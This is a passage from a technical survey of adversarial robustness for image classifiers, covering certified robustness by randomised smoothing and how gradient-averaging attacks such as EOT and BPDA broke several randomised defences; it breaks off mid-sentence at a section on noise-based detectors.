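The first proof of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their noisy network $A$ satisfies

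$$\Pr[A(x) \in S] \le e^{\beta}\,\Pr[A(x') \in S] + \gamma$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and any two images $x$ and $x'$ that are at most $L$ apart. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ limit how far the distribution of outputs can shift.

The average score of each class obeys the same inequality. If $\gamma$ is tiny, an attacker can at worst divide the leading class's average score by $e^\beta$ and multiply the runner-up's by $e^\beta$. The leader therefore stays ahead whenever

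$$\mathbb{E}[A_1(x)] > e^{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[A_2(x)] + (1+e^{\beta})\,\gamma ,$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the scores of the leader and the runner-up. When the noise goes directly into the pixels, the inequality holds for Gaussian noise with $\sigma = L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\gamma)}/\beta$ and $\beta \le 1$. For a given noise level, one can solve for the largest $L$ that still passes the test.

Lecuyer and colleagues used their defence, PixelDP, to produce the first certificates for ImageNet. To avoid retraining a large network from scratch, they trained a small autoencoder (a network that reproduces its own input) with noise inside it, placed it in front of an existing Inception v3 network and fine-tuned the combination. The *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius, was 60% at an $L_2$ radius of 0.1. Ordinary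 accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The privacy argument gives a valid radius but a needlessly small one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius that the vote shares can justify. They start from any base classifier $f$ and define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big].$$

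So $g$ answers with the class that $f$ would choose most often over all possible draws of the noise $\eta$. Each draw counts as one vote, however confident the network is. Let $p_A$ be the winner's share of the votes. With two classes, $g$ gives the same answer at every point closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is zero for a class with 50% of the votes, 0.64 for one with 90%, and 1.16 for one with 99%.

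The proof looks for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. Suppose the attacker moves the image by $\delta$. All we know about $f$ is that it assigns class A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and we want the smallest share it could assign to A among the noisy copies of $x + \delta$. The two clouds of copies overlap, and a point $z$ is more common in the second cloud than in the first by a factor of

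$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore assigns A to the points furthest back in that direction, which are relatively rare in the second cloud, until they make up a share $p_A$ of the first. Its boundary is flat, at right angles to $\delta$, and at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving the image by $\delta$ brings it closer to this boundary and leaves class A with a share of

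$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The winning class's share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than the theorem's radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce that share to 75% at worst.

For an ordinary network, the same formula only estimates the distance to the boundary, because it assumes a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance whatever the boundary's shape. If a network classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.05$, the vote over noisy copies cannot change within a distance of 0.116, although the network itself may still have an adversarial example closer than that.

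With more than two classes, the general formula also uses the runner-up's share $p_B$:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If the winning class has 70% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, this gives a guaranteed radius of $0.90\sigma$. Treating all the remaining votes as belonging to one other class gives only $0.52\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues use this simpler formula in practice because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single class.

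For a class with 99% of the votes and a single rival, the new proof gives a radius of $2.33\sigma$, compared with $0.55\sigma$ from the privacy argument. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues, based on a measure from information theory called Rényi divergence, gives a radius between the two. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, still ranks the new proof's worst-case analysis above both earlier approaches.

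$R$ is the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same vote shares at $x$ whose smoothed answer changes. But a particular network can be robust to perturbations much larger than its certified radius. For example, with $\sigma = 1$, suppose a classifier on a line answers B between $-0.524$ and $0.524$ and A everywhere else. At zero, A wins 60% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.25. B's share is highest at zero, where it is only 40%, so A wins the vote at every point on the line and no perturbation can change the answer.

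### Why the base network needs noise in training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is only useful if the network labels most noisy copies of an image correctly. A network trained on clean images may fail to do so because, at the noise levels that smoothing uses, noisy images look very different from the training images. Lecuyer and colleagues found that leaving the noise out of training reduced certified accuracy to almost zero.

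Certificates for other types of noise show the same effect. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. For one of the earlier methods, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 10.6%, about chance, when the network was trained without noise to 55.7% when it was trained with noise.

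Gaussian augmentation was a weak defence by itself because it left rare mistakes for an attacker to find, but in a vote, rare mistakes hardly matter. The augmentation also fits the goal of smoothing mathematically. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of the correct class's vote share, but a vote is all or nothing and has no useful gradient. Cohen and colleagues replace each vote with the softmax probability of the correct class. Because the logarithm is concave,

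$$\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[p_y(x+\eta)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\log p_y(x+\eta)\big],$$

where $p_y$ is that probability. The right-hand side is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy copies. Lowering that loss therefore raises a lower bound on something close to the ideal objective.

The training noise should match the test noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ at test time, certified accuracy was lower whenever the base network was trained with a different noise level, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

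### Estimating the vote shares

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so both the answer and the radius must be estimated from samples. To certify an image, the program first labels a small sample of noisy copies, typically 100, and picks the most common class. It then labels a fresh sample, typically 100,000 copies, and counts how many get that class. From this count, it computes a lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ on the true share. If the limit is above one half, the program reports the class with a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$, and otherwise it abstains.

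The lower limit comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If $k$ of the $n$ copies got the chosen class, $\underline{p_A}$ is the share at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\,\underline{p_A}^{\,i}\,(1-\underline{p_A})^{n-i} = \alpha .$$

If the true share were lower than this, a count as high as $k$ would be even less likely. The limit therefore exceeds the true share in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so the chance of a false certificate for any one image is at most 0.1%. This assumes that the noise is Gaussian and the arithmetic is exact. Faults in random-number generators or rounding errors can invalidate a certificate.

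The second sample has to be fresh because the program chose the class for doing well in the first one. Suppose there are two classes, each with exactly half of the true votes, so the correct radius is zero. With ten votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the program issues a certificate only if all ten agree, which gives a lower limit of 0.501. If it picked the class beforehand, all ten votes go to that class by chance in one of 1,024 runs on average, which is within the promised 0.1%. If it instead picks the winner of the same ten votes, it issues a certificate when all ten go to either class, so the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. Instead of drawing a fresh sample, the program can compute limits that hold for all classes at once, as Lecuyer and colleagues did, though this makes the margins slightly wider.

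Across a whole test set, a few certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues give a small correction for this. It lowers a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images to about 48%, with a 0.1% chance that the corrected figure is still too high.

### Predicting and abstaining

Predicting with the classifier takes far fewer samples than certifying it. To predict, the program labels perhaps 100 noisy copies and answers only if the top class leads the runner-up by more than chance could plausibly explain. If 100 votes split between two classes and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the top class needs at least 67. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The extra copies raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%, because most of the abstentions were on images that the full vote would have got wrong.

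The certificate applies to $g$, the ideal vote over all possible draws, but a user only sees a finite vote. If the certificate is true and the original image was classified correctly, the finite vote returns a wrong class within the certified radius with probability at most $\alpha$. It can still abstain. If an attacker pushes the winning class's share down to just above one half, the program abstains most of the time, even though $g$'s answer stays the same. The certificate doesn't rule out this attack, which matters if, for example, a person has to check every image on which the program abstains. The finite vote can also vary between runs unless one fixes the random seed, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) do in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

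### The cap that sampling sets

The number of samples limits the radius, however robust the classifier is. In the best case, all $n$ votes agree. The sum in the Clopper-Pearson formula then has only one term, $\underline{p_A}^{\,n} = \alpha$, so

$$\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

The table gives this cap for $\alpha = 0.001$, along with the radius when 99% of the votes agree. With a true share of 99% and unlimited samples, the radius would be $2.33\sigma$.

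| Votes | Lower limit if all agree | Largest possible radius | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | $1.50\sigma$ | $1.35\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ | $1.98\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | $3.20\sigma$ | $2.21\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ | $2.29\sigma$ |

A thousand times as many votes raises the cap by a factor of only 2.5. By the same formula, a radius of $4\sigma$ needs about 218,000 unanimous votes, and $5\sigma$ needs about 24 million. A classifier that returned A for every input would be robust to perturbations of any size, but with 100,000 votes its certified radius would still be $3.81\sigma$.

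For most images, disagreement among the votes limits the radius more than the number of votes does. When 99% of votes agree, going from 1,000 to 100,000 votes increases the radius by only 16%.

### What the first certificates achieved

The table shows Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for a 110-layer network, trained separately for each noise level. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

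| Noise level $\sigma$ | Cap on radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at smaller ones. At $\sigma = 1.00$, the classifier misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. The sudden drops to 0% come from the sampling cap. At $\sigma = 0.25$, for example, no image can have a radius above 0.95, even if every vote is for the same class.

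On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The best noise level differs for each radius, so accuracy on unaltered images also varied, at 67%, 57% and 44% respectively. A perturbation of length 1.0 could, for example, change 1,000 pixel values by about 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale.

In 2019, these figures were much better than those of other certification methods. Those methods had to analyse the network layer by layer or solve an optimisation problem about it, and none worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Smoothing only needs to run the network. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest of these methods on CIFAR-10, using the same small network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

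### Better base networks

Because the theorem applies to any base classifier, most of the later progress came from networks that label noisy images more accurately. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced an attack on the smoothed classifier and used it for adversarial training, which improved the vote shares without changing the certificate.

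Another method, *denoised smoothing*, adds the noise, removes it with a denoising network, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the theorem's base classifier. Early versions did worse than networks trained on noise because their denoisers were not good enough.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. Such a model trains on images of the form

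$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta', \qquad \eta' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $a_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ increases, so later steps are noisier. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image. To match the two, the program finds the step at which $(1-a_t)/a_t = \sigma^2$ and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step. Running the usual many-step process takes longer and also made the classifier less accurate. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the extra steps destroy information, since each one adds a little new noise.

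The table compares certified accuracies that they compiled from the original papers, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 2.0% | – | 16.0% | – | – |
| Trained on noise (2019) | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarially trained (2019) | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
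| Custom denoiser (2020) | 41.0% | 19.0% | 33.0% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The PixelDP figures reflect its weaker proof as well as its networks. The diffusion denoiser helps most at small radii, and at a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet it does worse than adversarial training. Its ImageNet classifier had 82.8% accuracy on unaltered images at the noise level used for radius 0.5. The diffusion approach used much larger classifiers trained on extra data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods. For CIFAR-10, the table shows the version whose classifier was fine-tuned on denoised images. Without fine-tuning, it scored 63.0% at a radius of 0.5.

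### Choosing the noise level for each image

Some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, so a single noise level suits few of them well. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image could help, but it can invalidate the proof, which compares votes at $x$ and $x + \delta$ under the same noise. If a small perturbation changes the chosen $\sigma$, the votes at $x$ no longer limit the votes at $x + \delta$.

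Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. They check this by using a smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ from a short list and certifying a radius for that choice. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image at the chosen noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. Each certificate may fail with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the total failure probability is at most $\alpha$.

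The added stage increases test-time computation by 60% but also raises certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains over earlier image-dependent methods were 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet, they were 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. A relative gain of 20% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) steers the denoising of each image towards a better result, but still reports that smoothing can certify only against small attacks and reduces accuracy on legitimate images.

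### Reducing the number of samples

In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would have taken about two months on one graphics card, so Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. Newer hardware is faster, but the networks have also grown. The CIFAR-10 version of the diffusion method processes 825 noisy copies a second on an A100 card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this slowness the main weakness of randomised smoothing.

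The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) analyses how much the radius shrinks. As the table of caps shows, using 1,000 votes instead of 100,000 reduces the largest possible radius by about a third, but a radius based on 99% agreement falls by only 14%.

Another option is to choose when to stop sampling based on the votes so far. To check only whether an image's radius reaches 0.5, a few hundred votes may be enough if the majority is clear, but a close vote needs many more. Clopper-Pearson limits don't allow this, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Checking the limit after every vote and stopping when it looks favourable gives many chances to be wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* uses confidence sequences, which are limits that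 hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the program can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

Two other proposals replace the votes with a calculation. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict how the votes would split. This avoids nearly all the sampling, but the Clopper-Pearson limit is valid only for real, independent draws, so a certificate based on predicted counts is only as reliable as the predictor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and describes its certificates as statistically sound. Real networks are not linear, so how far that claim holds depends on how well the method accounts for the approximation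 error.

Faster certification can still produce a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high where security is critical. It instead limits how quickly the network's outputs can change as its input changes, which gives a certificate without sampling. The paper scales this method to networks with around a billion parameters, so smoothing is no longer the only way to certify a large network.

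### Weak guarantees for the $L_\infty$ norm

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within an $L_2$ distance, while most adversarial training benchmarks use $L_\infty$. Changing each of $d$ values by at most $\epsilon$ gives an $L_2$ distance of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a certificate of radius $R$ covers $L_\infty$ changes of up to $R/\sqrt{d}$, which is very small for large images.

| | Values per image | $L_\infty$ budget covered by a radius of 0.5 | Radius needed for 8/255 |
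|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of less than one brightness step per value. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2, which the cap for 100,000 samples rules out unless $\sigma$ is at least 3.2. On CIFAR-10 the required radius is only 1.74, but the noise-trained classifiers of 2019 had a certified accuracy of at most 14% even at 1.5. A better proof from the same vote shares could not enlarge the certified region, because the region those shares certify is exactly an $L_2$ ball.

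The problem is less severe at higher resolution than the table suggests. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the certified $L_2$ radius can double too. But $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, so the certified $L_\infty$ budget stays the same.

Other kinds of noise suit other norms. In the $L_1$ results for CIFAR-10 mentioned above, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 69.8% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the better of two methods that used Laplace noise. For $L_\infty$, Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that their own bounds were too loose for a practical defence.

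## How is a randomised defence attacked, and which ones proved weaker than reported?

Unlike randomised smoothing, most defences that draw random numbers at test time have no proof of robustness. Their reported robustness comes from testing them against attacks, usually PGD. At each step, PGD computes the gradient for one random draw, but the classifier makes new draws when it labels the finished image. The attack can therefore fail because its gradients are too noisy, even when adversarial examples exist. For most of the defences below, robust accuracy fell sharply under attacks with better gradients.

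### Averaging the gradient over many draws

Suppose a defence applies a random transformation $t$, such as added noise or random resizing, before the network sees the image. Write $f$ for the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, such as the network's loss. A perturbation should work for most draws of $t$, so the attacker maximises the average of $f(t(x))$. That average is a sum weighted by the probability $p(t)$ of each transformation, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

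$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \nabla_x \sum_t p(t)\, f(t(x)) = \sum_t p(t)\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average by averaging the gradients of a few draws. This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Combined with PGD, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw $K$ new transformations and compute the gradient for each.
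3. Average the $K$ gradients and take one PGD step along the sign of the average.
4. Move the image back inside the budget if the step left it, and return to step 2.

After the last step, the evaluator scores the image on fresh draws, and how many of those are needed is a separate question.

A numerical example shows why $K$ matters. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the mean gradient. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two are almost perpendicular. Averaging $K$ draws shortens the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about

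$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/K}}.$$

The cosine is 0.32 for one draw, 0.83 for 20 and 0.96 for 100, where 1 means a perfect direction and 0 a useless one. Computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, $K$, so going from 20 draws to 100 takes five times as long for a modest gain.

### Transformations without a usable gradient

EOT needs a gradient for each draw, but some transformations, such as rounding, don't have a useful one. Athalye and colleagues get around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attack uses the real transformation $g$ to compute the network's output, and replaces $g$ with a similar differentiable function only when it computes the gradient. If $g$ changes the image very little, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

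$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

For example, if $g$ rounds a pixel value of 0.37 to 0.4, the attack computes the network's gradient at 0.4 and uses it to change the 0.37. The forward computation must still use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

BPDA and EOT can be combined when a transformation is both random and non-differentiable. Athalye and colleagues did this for two ImageNet defences, one that deletes random pixels and fills them back in, and one that rebuilds the image from patches of other, clean images. The strongest defences in the original paper had kept over 60% accuracy, but the combined attack reduced the strongest one to 0% at the smallest budget that paper considered.

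The identity is a bad approximation if a transformation moves pixels. If the transformation mirrors the image, the attack changes the left side according to gradients that belong to the right side. Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a general-purpose method, because it needs a function that is already almost differentiable.

### Averaging losses or averaging logits

An attacker also has to choose whether to average losses or outputs, because the two methods give different gradients. Plain EOT computes a loss for every draw and averages the losses. Many defences average the network's outputs over several draws before picking a class, so the attacker could instead average the outputs first and compute one loss from the result.

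Suppose there are two classes and two draws. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 in the first draw and 0.01 in the second. The second draw is already fooled, so the attacker should concentrate on the first. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to one minus the correct class's probability, which is 0.01 for the first draw and 0.99 for the second, so averaging the losses gives the second draw 99 times as much weight. Averaging the logits before computing the loss gives both draws equal weight.

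Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared these options. Averaging the losses gave the weakest attack. Averaging the probabilities first gave a stronger one, and averaging the logits gave the strongest, even though the defence itself averages probabilities.

The stronger attacks also had gradients that varied less from one random draw to the next. This fits a standard result for smooth convex problems, in which the error after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $1/T + s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the noise level of the gradient. When the second term dominates, halving $s$ gives about the same error in a quarter of the steps.

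### Random pruning, resizing and masking

*Stochastic activation pruning* sets randomly chosen neurons in each layer to zero and scales up the rest. Its original test used only one gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at every step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the defence divides by numbers very close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under the strict ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

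The derivation of EOT doesn't strictly apply to this defence. It assumes that the probabilities $p(t)$ are the same for every image, but here a neuron's chance of being dropped depends on how active it is, which depends on the image. A plain average of gradients leaves out that dependence, but it was evidently accurate enough for the attack.

Another defence resizes each ImageNet picture from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. Its inventors attacked it using a small, fixed set of combinations of size and position, which reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible.

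EOT draws a few new patterns from the 12,528 possible ones at each step, so the perturbation can't overfit to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues got every image classified as their chosen wrong class and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, again under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

Some later evaluations still left out the averaging. *ME-Net*, a 2019 defence, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image with methods for filling in incomplete matrices. Its original evaluation used BPDA and repeated the attack from several starting points, but restarting doesn't make each gradient less noisy. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the standard version kept 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained version kept 50%. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws at each step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%.

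The 32% is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without ME-Net, which exceeds 40% on the same type of network. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was too weak to produce good adversarial examples. They also attacked the standard version's network without deletion or reconstruction, and couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%. So most of the 15% accuracy that survived seems to come from how the network was trained rather than from the randomness at test time.

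Averaging gradients can also defeat defences that use no random numbers. In a *k-winners-take-all* network, each layer keeps only its largest activations. Tiny changes to the image therefore make the output jump, and the gradient at one point doesn't reliably show how the output changes nearby. At each step of their attack, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. The attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network of this kind, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

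### A network with random weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) put the randomness in the weights in *ADV-BNN*. They used a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation and the network draws new weights every time it processes an image. They trained it on PGD examples and found that averaging 10 to 20 draws was enough for a prediction.

They reported large gains over ordinary adversarial training. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.035, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 45.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.4% to 37.6% on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs. The random weights didn't help without adversarial training.

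Random weights make the gradients noisy. Liu and colleagues drew new weights at every step of their attack and argued that the noise would cancel out over many steps. As evidence, they showed that accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000.

This argument holds for steps that shrink over time, but PGD normally uses steps of a fixed size. If the average of a pixel's gradient across draws is one-third of its standard deviation, as in the example above, a single draw gives the right direction only 63% of the time. With steps of a quarter of the budget, the pixel value keeps moving back and forth, and on average it reaches only about two-thirds of the allowed change, however many steps the attack takes. With 20 draws per step, the direction is right 93% of the time, and the average change rises to 98% of the budget. Accuracy can therefore level off as the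 number of steps grows, even though a less noisy attack would reduce it much further.

In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) tested this on the STL-10 network that Liu and colleagues had released. The attack averaged the gradient over several draws of the weights and ran for 150 steps, since more steps made no difference. Each prediction averaged 40 draws. Zimmermann also retuned ordinary adversarial training to get a stronger baseline.

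| Network and attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.035 | Accuracy at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as first reported | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained and attacked with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

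Averaging the gradients removed most of Adv-BNN's reported advantage. Its lead over the original baseline shrank from 10.2 points to 2.9 at the smaller budget, and from 14.1 to 1.6 at the larger one. Retuning the baseline removed the rest, but lowered the baseline's clean accuracy by more than nine points. At the smaller budget, Adv-BNN was about as robust as the retuned network and six points more accurate on clean images.

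Retraining Adv-BNN with averaged gradients made it slightly more robust than the other networks, though Zimmermann concedes that the choice of training settings may explain the advantage. The comment covers only STL-10 because the published code for the other data sets had problems, so it does not test the CIFAR-10 claim.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The *Barrage of Random Transforms* applies a random selection of transformations to each image in random order. They include noise, blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression. Raff and colleagues introduced the defence in 2019 and reported that it had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

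Several of the transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each one and used these networks as the approximations in BPDA. To check how well this worked, Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, because Raff and colleagues helped with details but couldn't release their code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a budget of 16/255, and changed only how the attack computed the gradient of the transformations.

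| Gradient of the transformations | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitating networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient where one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitating networks worked worse than the identity, which ignores the transformations. One likely reason is that each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping a 224 × 224 image can move pixels much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images already changed by other transformations. Because the transformations are applied in sequence, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

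Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that defences of this type use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test them properly. They then built the most robust version they could, with an automated search that tuned how often and how strongly each transformation was applied. Their attack on it averaged the logits, gave extra weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, and used momentum, which combines each new gradient with those from earlier steps. Momentum helps because it averages over steps as well as random draws.

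| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Plain EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Plain EOT overestimated robust accuracy by more than 64 points on Imagenette but by only four on CIFAR-10, so a weak attack doesn't always produce a large error. All three parts of the new attack contributed. Accuracy on Imagenette fell only to 23% with the momentum method alone, and to 51% with the other two parts. The attack also needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

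The 6.3% applies to the version that Sitawarin and colleagues designed. The lowest accuracy they report for their copy of the original Barrage is 25.2%, under a weaker attack. The original ImageNet network could behave differently from either, but Raff and colleagues' tests of it can't support their claim.

AutoAttack did badly because its designers built it for classifiers that always give the same answer for the same image. It usually stops as soon as an image is misclassified, but a randomised classifier may misclassify an image because of a single unlucky draw. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted a single misclassification at any point in the attack as a success, accuracy on Imagenette under AutoAttack was still 77.3%.

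They also tried to strengthen the defence by training it on examples from 50 steps of their own attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below ordinary adversarial training (45.3%) and TRADES (46.9%). On Imagenette it rose only to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Fifty steps were too few to find strong adversarial examples on Imagenette, and training with a thousand steps would have taken too much computation.

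### Detectors based on noise and distance

Two defences from 2019 try to detect and reject adversarial examples. They rely on how an image behaves under random noise and how far it is from the decision boundary, the same two quantities that Gaussian augmentation and the DeepFool penalty use. Tramèr and colleagues broke both defences on CIFAR-10.

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, assumes that adversarial examples are less stable under noise than natural images. If $y$ is the class that the network predicts, the detector computes for every other class $i$

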